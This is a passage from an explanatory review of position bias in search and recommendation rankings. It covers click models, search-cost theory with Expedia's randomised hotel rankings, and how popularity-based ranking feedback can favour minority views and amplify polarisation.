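Not every result has to appear in every position. If one result has appeared in positions 1 and 2, and another in positions 2 and 3, the analyst can compare positions 1 and 3 through position 2. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) showed that swaps must link all the positions in this way. Some logs already contain such swaps, because companies test different ranking systems on different users.

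In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) study two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One part of the model scores the result, another scores its position, and the sum gives the log-odds of a click. They prove that the model can separate the two scores even when no results are swapped between positions, provided that results with similar features appear in different positions and small differences in features make only small differences in relevance. This becomes harder as the number of features grows, since fewer results are then similar in all of them.

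They tested this on simulated clicks from a million user sessions. The model with a separate score for every result failed to recover the position effects when the ranking never changed, but recovered them once some pages appeared in random order. Models that used features recovered them even with a fixed ranking, provided the models had the right form.

The existing ranking made the errors worse when the model had the wrong form. For example, that ranking may have been based on information that the new model lacks. Top results then get more clicks than the model's features can explain, and the model may wrongly attribute the extra clicks to their position. Giving more weight to results in positions where they rarely appeared reduced this problem, but only when the ranking varied.

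### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

The position-based model is still widely used, and researchers are still improving methods for fitting it. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that existing methods give a single estimate for each parameter, although many combinations of values may fit the clicks equally well. Their method gives a range of plausible values for each appeal and examination probability. They acknowledge that training can in theory shrink these ranges to single points, so they treat the ranges as a rough guide to uncertainty.

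*Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) borrows the control-function method from econometrics. This method first models how the system assigned positions, then includes the part of the assignment left unexplained in the model that predicts clicks. It produced better rankings than existing corrections. The paper also corrects the clicks that developers use to choose between versions of a ranking system, because uncorrected clicks can lead them to pick the wrong version.

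The benefit of correcting for position has been harder to show on real search data. Baidu released logs of over 1.2 billion sessions, with expert ratings of nearly 400,000 results. Hager and colleagues (2024) found that high positions had a clear advantage in these logs. The standard corrections for this advantage improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently bring the rankings closer to the experts' judgements. The choice of training objective and features made a larger difference.

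The corrections may still have worked, since the experts may have valued different things from the users. The test also depends on how well a model generalises to new queries, because only 13% of the queries the experts rated appeared in the training data. But a model that predicts clicks better won't necessarily rank results better.

### When looking is costly

Economists treat looking at an option as a choice. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) applies Martin Weitzman's 1979 theory of search to online hotel booking. A traveller sees each hotel's price, stars and review score on the list. Clicking on a hotel reveals how much she would like it, but takes time and effort. This search cost, *c*, is higher for hotels further down the list.

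Each hotel has a reservation value *z*. If she already had an option worth exactly *z*, she would be indifferent between clicking on the hotel and not bothering:

$$c=\int_z^\infty (u-z)\,f(u)\,du$$

Here *u* is what the hotel may turn out to be worth to her, and *f* describes how likely each value is. Her best plan is to click on hotels from the highest reservation value to the lowest, stop when her best find is worth more than the reservation value of every remaining hotel, and then take the best option she has.

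Suppose hotel *A* looks worth exactly its price, and *B* looks worth $10 more than its price. A click reveals that a hotel is either $50 better or $50 worse than it looked, with equal chances. Looking costs $5 in the first position and $15 in the second, and booking nothing is worth $0. If *v* is what a hotel looks worth beyond its price, the equation becomes *c* = (*v* + 50 − *z*)/2, so *z* = *v* + 50 − 2*c*:

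| | Reservation value in first position | Reservation value in second position |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | $40 | $20 |
| *B* | $50 | $30 |

In either order, she clicks on the first hotel and books it if it turns out well, which happens half the time. Otherwise she clicks on the second and books that if it turns out well. She therefore books hotel *A* with probability 1/2 when it comes first and 1/4 when it comes second. Once she clicks on *A*, she books it half the time in either position, so the ranking affects her booking only by affecting what she clicks on.

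In some search problems, the theory allows position to affect purchases after a click. If she had to book one of the two hotels, she would book *B* every time she clicked on it in the second position, but only three quarters of the time when she clicked on it in the first. Whether position has this effect in practice is an empirical question.

### Hotels in random order

Ursu's data come from an experiment by the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. They cover 166,036 searches and 4.5 million hotel listings. In about a third of the searches, Expedia showed the hotels in random order. In those searches, a hotel's quality was unrelated to its position, so any systematic difference in clicks or purchases between positions had to come from the position itself.

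When hotels appeared in the random order, travellers clicked more often on those near the top. A hotel in the first five positions was 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below the twentieth. This is a large difference, since the average hotel on a page got a click about 4% of the time.

A hotel's position had no detectable effect on whether travellers booked it after clicking. Those who clicked on a hotel in the top five were only 0.01 percentage points more likely to book it than those who clicked on one below the twentieth. The margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, and about 7% of clicks in the random order led to a booking, so the data rule out a large effect but not a small one.

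With Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. Data from the random order suggest that they got more bookings per click because Expedia had placed better hotels at the top. An analyst with data only from the usual ranking might instead conclude that a high position makes people more willing to book a hotel they have already examined.

Travellers may click near the top because looking further takes effort, or because they expect the best hotels to be there. To separate these explanations, Ursu used advertisements for discounted, unnamed hotels. Expedia often put one in the fifth position, which pushed the fifth hotel into the sixth. The hotel was still fifth in Expedia's ranking, so travellers had no new reason to doubt its quality, but its chance of being clicked fell by about 2 percentage points. Ursu concludes that position affects the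 effort of searching. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the estimate is only borderline significant and the advertisement itself may have attracted some of the clicks.

Ursu's later article from this research, also called *The Power of Rankings*, estimates the average effect of a position as equivalent to $1.92. Earlier estimates without random rankings went as high as $35. Ursu also simulated a ranking by estimated value to the traveller and found that it would benefit both travellers and Expedia. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combined about a million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments and also found that such a ranking can raise revenue.

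The Expedia data include only searches with at least one click, so they leave out people who looked at the list and left immediately. They also overrepresent searches that ended in a booking. The results may therefore not apply to everyone who used the site, although neither problem explains why clicks fell with position when the order was random. In 93% of the searches the traveller clicked on just one hotel, so the data contain few direct comparisons between hotels.

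### Learning about the page

Weitzman's traveller knows how good hotels tend to be before she starts. Ma (2026) drops this assumption in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*. The user in this model learns how good the page is as she inspects the results, and compares her best find so far with what she now expects from the rest.

A mediocre result can then keep her searching longer than an excellent or a terrible one. She may stop after an excellent result because she has what she wants, or after a terrible one because she expects the rest of the page to be bad too. In cascade models, by contrast, a better result can only make her more likely to stop.

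A user may stop after one result because she liked it, because it disappointed her, or because she had planned to look only at the first. The number of results she inspected does not show which reason applies, though purchase data show whether she bought anything from the list.

Ma also used the Baidu logs to train a ranking model on how far down the page users looked. Its rankings agreed more closely with the experts' judgements than those of comparable models trained on clicks. This result is encouraging because the standard click corrections had not consistently improved performance on the same logs, but it comes from only one dataset.

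Other recent evidence suggests that people adjust their search as they go. De Lara and Dean cite a 2023 study by Hodgson and Lewis that found evidence of learning in consumers' searches, and another from the same year, by Ursu and co-authors, that found signs of fatigue. In de Lara and Dean's laboratory experiment, the best option people had seen so far affected how likely they were to stop. This result counts against models in which people decide before they start how far to search, including the model of random search depth, although the experiment used sums of money, not products.

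### Three listings of the same phone

Suppose an online shop lists a phone first and a rival phone second, then adds two more listings of the first phone directly below the original. The rival drops to fourth and should lose some clicks because fewer shoppers will look that far. But a shopper who has rejected the first phone has no reason to accept an identical copy, so the copies shouldn't take any further clicks from the rival.

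In the position-based model, the rival loses clicks only because it moves down the list. If the examination probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and both phones have appeal 0.4, the rival's click probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 when two copies of the first phone move it from second place to fourth. Less realistically, the model assumes that shoppers judge each copy afresh, so the expected number of clicks on the first phone and its copies rises from 0.4 to 0.73 per shopper.

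The rival does worse under the cascade model. A shopper gets three separate chances to like the first phone, so the probability that she reaches the rival and clicks on it falls from 0.24 to 0.09. If she recognised the copies and skipped them, it would stay at 0.24. Counting each copy as a new chance is the same mistake as giving a traveller a second chance to notice a bus.

Search models can lead to the same mistake if they treat what a person learns about one option as independent of what she learns about the others. Suppose the earlier example also has a copy of hotel *A* between *A* and *B*, and the third position costs $25. If *A* disappoints the traveller, the theory predicts that she will click on the copy next, as if it might turn out better. The predicted probability that she books *B* falls from 1/4 to 1/8. A traveller who recognised the copy would skip it and still book *B* with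 probability 1/4. In Ma's model, a bad result lowers the user's expectations of the whole page, but she learns no more from it about a copy than about any other result.

A Luce rule with a bonus for position has the original problem with duplicates. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, use such a rule in an example, as part of a theory of rankings that respond to past choices. If option *a* has value *v*(*a*) and stands in position *k*(*a*), which has the bonus *λ*, its probability is

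$$p(a)=\frac{v(a)+\lambda_{k(a)}}{\sum_b\big(v(b)+\lambda_{k(b)}\big)}$$

Every copy adds to the total below the line, so it takes probability from all the other options, even those above it.

None of the click models that Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis review is based on the attribute rule, and neither Ursu nor Ma uses it. No published model of ranked results appears to use it. But it would be easy to combine the rule with random search depth, so that a shopper looks at the first few listings and then applies the rule to those she has seen.

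Suppose a phone is listed first, and a shopper reading from the top looks at one listing with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.3 and three with probability 0.2. The phone and its rival have one attribute each, with equal values, and all listings of the phone share its attribute equally. When the rival is listed second, the shopper sees it with probability 0.5 and chooses it with overall probability 0.25. If the shop puts a copy of the phone between them, she sees the rival with probability 0.2 and chooses it with overall probability 0.10. Under the Luce rule, the last figure would be about 0.07, because the copy would also take a share from the rival among shoppers who see all three listings.

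A shop could test this by putting the copy below the rival instead. The rival then keeps its position, and the attribute rule predicts that its probability will stay at 0.25, whereas the Luce rule predicts a fall to about 0.22. The cascade and position-based models also predict no change, since in both a listing never affects those above it. To distinguish these models from the attribute rule, the shop would also need to try the copy above the rival.

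## What happens when clicks determine the next ranking?

Many websites rank results by popularity, so each click changes the list that later users see. An early lead can then sustain itself, and a worse result may stay above a better one. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2016) describes a less obvious effect, in which a view attracts more readers in total when fewer sites express it. The model takes its attributes from Gul and colleagues, but it lets a site's rank affect which attribute people choose, which the attribute rule does not allow. An experiment with pictures of cats and dogs gives strong evidence that rank affects this choice, and weaker evidence that a view gains readers when fewer sites express it.

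### A search engine that follows clicks

In the model, people search for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each site's answer never changes. Users arrive one at a time, and each reads one site. Each user has her own view, which is correct with probability *p*, and an impression of which answer most sites give, which is correct with probability *µ*.

These two pieces of information define two attributes. A site that matches the user's own view is worth *γ* to her, and a site that gives what she thinks is the majority answer is worth 1 − *γ*. A site that does both is worth 1, and one that does neither is worth 0. Germano and Sobbrio divide each site's value by the number of sites that give the same answer. Without this step, an answer would gain readers whenever another site repeated it, just as buses gain passengers under the Luce rule when the company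 adds buses in another colour.

The ranking gives each site *m* a weight *r*ₘ, and the weights add up to one. If *v*ₘ is the site's value after the division, the user clicks on it with probability

$$\rho_m=\frac{r_m v_m}{\sum_k r_k v_k}$$

After each search, the search engine moves the weights a little towards these click probabilities:

$$r_m^{\text{new}}=\nu\,r_m+(1-\nu)\,\rho_m$$

where *ν* is slightly below 1. Users pay more attention to sites with a high rank but do not treat the rank as evidence that a site is right.

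### One site against twenty

Suppose 20 of 21 sites give the correct answer and one gives the wrong one. Users' own views are correct 55% of the time, *γ* is 0.33, and everyone knows which answer is in the majority. We can find the lone site's share of the traffic as follows:

1. The 55% of users who agree with the majority never click on the lone site, because it has neither attribute.
2. For the other 45%, the lone site is worth 0.33 and each of the others is worth 0.67/20 = 0.0335.
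3. If the search engine ranks the sites at random, these users choose the lone site with probability 0.33 on average. It gets 0.45 × 0.33, or about 0.15 of all traffic.
4. Under popularity ranking, let *x* be the lone site's weight. The others share the remaining 1 − *x* equally. The ranking settles when the lone site's weight equals its share of the clicks:

$$x=0.45\cdot\frac{0.33x}{0.33x+0.0335(1-x)}$$

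5. Dividing by *x* and rearranging gives 0.33*x* + 0.0335(1 − *x*) = 0.1485, so *x* = 0.115/0.2965, or about 0.39.

Popularity ranking therefore raises the lone site's traffic from 15% to 39%. The equation also holds at *x* = 0, but the process moves away from that solution. The site starts with a weight of 1/21, or about 0.05, and gets 15% of the clicks, so its weight rises. Above 0.39, its share of the clicks is smaller than its weight, so the weight falls. At 0.39 the lone site ranks first, since each of the other sites has a weight of 0.03.

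The same calculation for other numbers of sites gives the following results, still with 21 sites in all:

| Sites with the wrong answer | Their total traffic, random ranking | Their total traffic, popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.15 | 0 |

When there are few wrong sites, each gets a large share of the clicks from users who want the answer these sites give. Those clicks move the sites up the ranking, where they also attract users who would otherwise have read the majority answer. When there are four or more wrong sites, the clicks are spread too thinly for any of them to keep its rank, and in the long run they lose all their traffic.

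Popularity ranking can therefore inform people better or worse than random ranking. With four wrong sites, everyone eventually reads the correct answer, but with only one, 39% of users read the wrong answer. Germano and Sobbrio conclude that making websites more accurate can leave readers less well informed, because the few remaining wrong sites attract more readers. The effect can also favour the correct answer. If only one site gave it, 55% of users would share that site's view, and its share of traffic would settle at about 50%.

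Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, warn that banning some sources of misinformation could increase its total readership. If a regulator removed two of the three wrong sites and left the 18 correct ones, the wrong answer's share would rise from 0.17 to 0.38. This assumes that people who want that answer will still look for it after the ban.

### Rank and the choice between views

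Gul and colleagues' attribute rule could include rank as an intensity. A user torn between her own view and the majority would draw "my view" with probability 0.33, then choose among the sites that share it in proportion to their rank weights. The ranking could then only move readers between sites with the same answer, so the wrong answer's total traffic would stay at 0.45 × 0.33, or about 0.15, whatever the ranking and however many sites gave that answer.

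In Germano and Sobbrio's model, rank also affects the choice between answers. Summing the formula over all the sites that give the same answer shows that the model multiplies each answer's value by the average weight of its sites. This average is 0.39 for the lone site and 0.03 for the majority's sites. Since these averages change as people click, the attributes don't have the fixed values that the attribute rule requires.

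The model can even violate regularity. Suppose one site gives the minority answer, two give the majority answer, and all three have equal weights. The torn user chooses the minority site with probability 0.33. If two more majority sites are added so far down the ranking that their weights are almost zero, the model divides by four instead of two. This halves the value of the visible majority sites, so the minority site's probability rises to about 0.50. No attribute rule can violate regularity in this way. It is also hard to see why sites that almost nobody notices should hurt the answer they support.

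The advantage of having fewer sites also depends on this division. If each site kept its full value however many others gave the same answer, only the total weight of each answer would matter, and the number of sites would drop out of the equation for *x*. So we need evidence both that rank shifts the choice between attributes and that extra options with the same attribute add little to that attribute's appeal.

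### Cats and dogs

Germano, Gómez and Le Mens tested a simpler version of the model with 786 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons for pictures of cats and dogs, clicked on one, and rated the picture that appeared. Only three or four buttons were visible without scrolling.

The experiment had eight conditions, with about 100 people in each. The lists contained 17, 12, 8 or 3 dog pictures, and the rest were cats. For each mix, one group saw the pictures ranked by how many clicks each had received so far, and another saw them in a fixed order. The dog pictures always started at the bottom.

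| Dog pictures | Clicks on dogs, popularity ranking | Clicks on dogs, fixed ranking | Dog people in the popularity group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 53% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 69% | 37% | 50% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 71% | 27% | 55% |

With popularity ranking, three dog pictures got more clicks in total than 17 did. With the fixed ranking, fewer dog pictures generally meant fewer clicks on dogs.

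Comparing the two rankings tests whether rank affects the choice between attributes. If rank only affected which dog or which cat people chose, dogs would get about the same share under both rankings. With three dog pictures, dogs got 71% under one ranking and 27% under the other, a gap of about seven standard errors. The groups differed slightly in how many dog people they contained, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Rank therefore moved people from cats to dogs, as Germano and Sobbrio assume.

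The evidence that fewer pictures attract more clicks is weaker. In each popularity condition, about 100 people used a single list one after another, so an early run of clicks could affect what everyone afterwards saw. There is only one such sequence of clicks for each number of dog pictures. The gap between 71% and 53% would be about 2.6 standard errors if people's choices were independent, but they were not, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap between 76% with eight pictures and 69% with 12 would be small even if the choices were independent.

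The groups were also unbalanced. The researchers asked about cats and dogs only after assigning people to conditions, and by chance the group with eight dog pictures contained the most dog people. This may explain why dogs did better there than in the group with three dog pictures.

To correct for the imbalance, Germano and colleagues fitted their model to all the data. They estimated that moving a picture up one place multiplied its chance of a click by 1.22, other things equal, or by about 44 over the 19 places from bottom to top. They then simulated groups of 100 people, each with the same mix. Dog pictures got 47%, 60%, 67% and 75% of the clicks as their number fell from 17 to 3, in line with the theory. But this result depends on the model, which already divides by the number of pictures.

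We can check that division against the fixed rankings. With the published estimates, the model predicts that dogs get 41% of the clicks when there are 17 dog pictures and 28% when there are three, close to the observed 44% and 27%. Without the division, the same estimates give about 65% and 8%. Refitting the model without the division might narrow the gap, but people seem to have chosen largely between cats and dogs rather than among 20 separate pictures. The labels probably encouraged this, since people could not see the pictures before clicking. News articles differ in more than which side they take, so an extra article may add more to its side's appeal than an extra picture did.

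### Leads that last

The advantage of having fewer sites applies to the total traffic to a group of similar options. Ranking feedback can also preserve a lead that an individual option gained over others by chance.

To study how clicks change the ranking, Germano and Sobbrio raise each site's weight to a power *α*, which measures how strongly rank attracts attention. Suppose two sites give the same answer and one has twice the weight of the other. If *α* is 1, it gets twice as many clicks and its relative lead stays the same. If *α* is 2, it gets four times as many and the lead grows. If *α* is 0.5, it gets only about 1.4 times as many and the lead shrinks. The rich get richer only when *α* is above 1, but the advantage of having fewer sites can appear at any positive *α*.

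When only the order of the results matters, a small lead can have lasting effects. Analytis and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions a popularity ranking eventually stops changing, but that more than one final order is possible. Their conditions cover the position-based click model.

Suppose result *a* has appeal 0.4 and result *b* has appeal 0.3. Everyone looks at the first position and half look at the second. If *a* is first, it gets 40 clicks per hundred users and *b* gets 15. If *b* is first, it gets 30 and *a* gets 20. Either order can therefore last, and a few early clicks may decide which one does. If 80% of users looked at the second position, *a* would get 32 clicks there while *b* got 30 in first, so *a* would eventually overtake *b*.

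A search engine that ranks by raw clicks can keep a worse result on top indefinitely, and collecting more clicks will not correct the mistake.

### The music market

The best-known experiment on this kind of feedback is the artificial music market that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts described in 2006. *Of Songs and Men* recounts that 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, took part on a website with 48 songs by little-known bands. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest saw what earlier participants had downloaded, shown in a way meant to influence them either weakly or strongly.

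The researchers divided each of the two influence groups into eight "worlds". All the worlds started out the same, but participants saw only the downloads from their own, so each world developed its own history. The researchers could compare these histories to see how much a song's success varied by chance. This was not possible in the cat and dog experiment, which had only one history per condition.

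Stronger influence made success more unequal and harder to predict. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) reanalysed the data and plotted the results of four worlds, where the most popular song had 19 to 40 times as many downloads as the least popular song that anyone downloaded.

Popular songs could benefit because people trusted other listeners' choices or because the songs were easier to find. The original experiment did not separate these explanations. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later studies that tried to. Hogg and Lerman found that position had twice the effect of social influence, and Abeliuk and co-authors found that ranking made outcomes more unpredictable than social influence did. One laboratory version showed no effect of social influence. Position may therefore explain much of what people usually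 attribute to imitation.

Changing the ranking rule could make success more predictable. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows that if such a market ranks songs by quality instead of downloads, it converges on predictable hits, and social influence speeds up their success. But the website would first have to estimate the songs' quality, and downloads are a poor measure of quality when they depend on position.

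Votes raise the same difficulty. *Good Question!* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and co-authors in which a single positive vote raised final ratings on a social news site by 25%. For the paper's own experiment, the researchers upvoted randomly chosen questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. An upvote there both encourages the asker and makes the question more visible, so they treat the two effects as entangled.

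In the music market, feedback added luck, which could favour any song. Germano and Sobbrio's effect is a systematic bias towards options from the smaller group, in every history or at least on average.

### Likes, shares and personalised lists

On social media, popularity often depends on likes and shares as well as clicks. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) extend the earlier models to this case. They still divide each side's appeal by its number of articles, and cite Gul and colleagues on identical alternatives. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + *η*.

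If *η* is 100, each click adds 51 on average when half an article's readers share it, and 11 when a tenth do. The model assumes that people with extreme views share more, so a larger *η* pushes extreme articles up the list, where moderate readers also see them. Activity on the platform rises, but so do polarisation and the average distance between what people read and the truth. The paper suggests a tax on likes and shares, which would give platforms a reason to choose a smaller *η*.

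Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018, when it gave more weight to shares and reactions. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, *Ranking for engagement* finds that people who relied on the internet, especially Facebook, for political information then became more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not. This comparison is weaker than an experiment, because people chose where to get their news and the update also made rankings more personal. Randomised experiments on Facebook before the 2020 US election found that ranking changed what people saw but not their political attitudes. *Ranking for engagement* argues that these three-month experiments may have been too short, and that changing a few users' feeds may miss the effects of changing everyone's.

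*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) tested the feedback directly with 1,534 people. Participants chose from lists of news articles on immigration, climate change, gender and vaccination, spread evenly from the far left to the far right. In one version, everyone saw the same ranking, and only clicks affected it. In the other, *η* was 100, and people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate rankings that responded only to their own group.

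In the second version, people on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, while clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the shared ranking, but 5.5 in the ranking for people on the right.

Each version ran three times per topic, with about 250 people per run, which is better than one run per condition. But the tests for extremism and polarisation treat every click as independent, although clicks in the same run affect each other, so the tests overstate how certain the results are. The experiment also changed personalisation and the reward for sharing together. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. Every political position started with the same number of articles, so the experiment does not test whether having fewer articles helps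 a side.

Personalisation can also weaken the feedback that makes popular items more popular. In a field experiment on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that personalised recommendations reduced the bias towards popular articles, with the percentage of popular items falling by over 4% relative to the control group. This is compatible with the polarisation result, because separate rankings stop one article from dominating everywhere but let the people in each group reinforce one another's choices.
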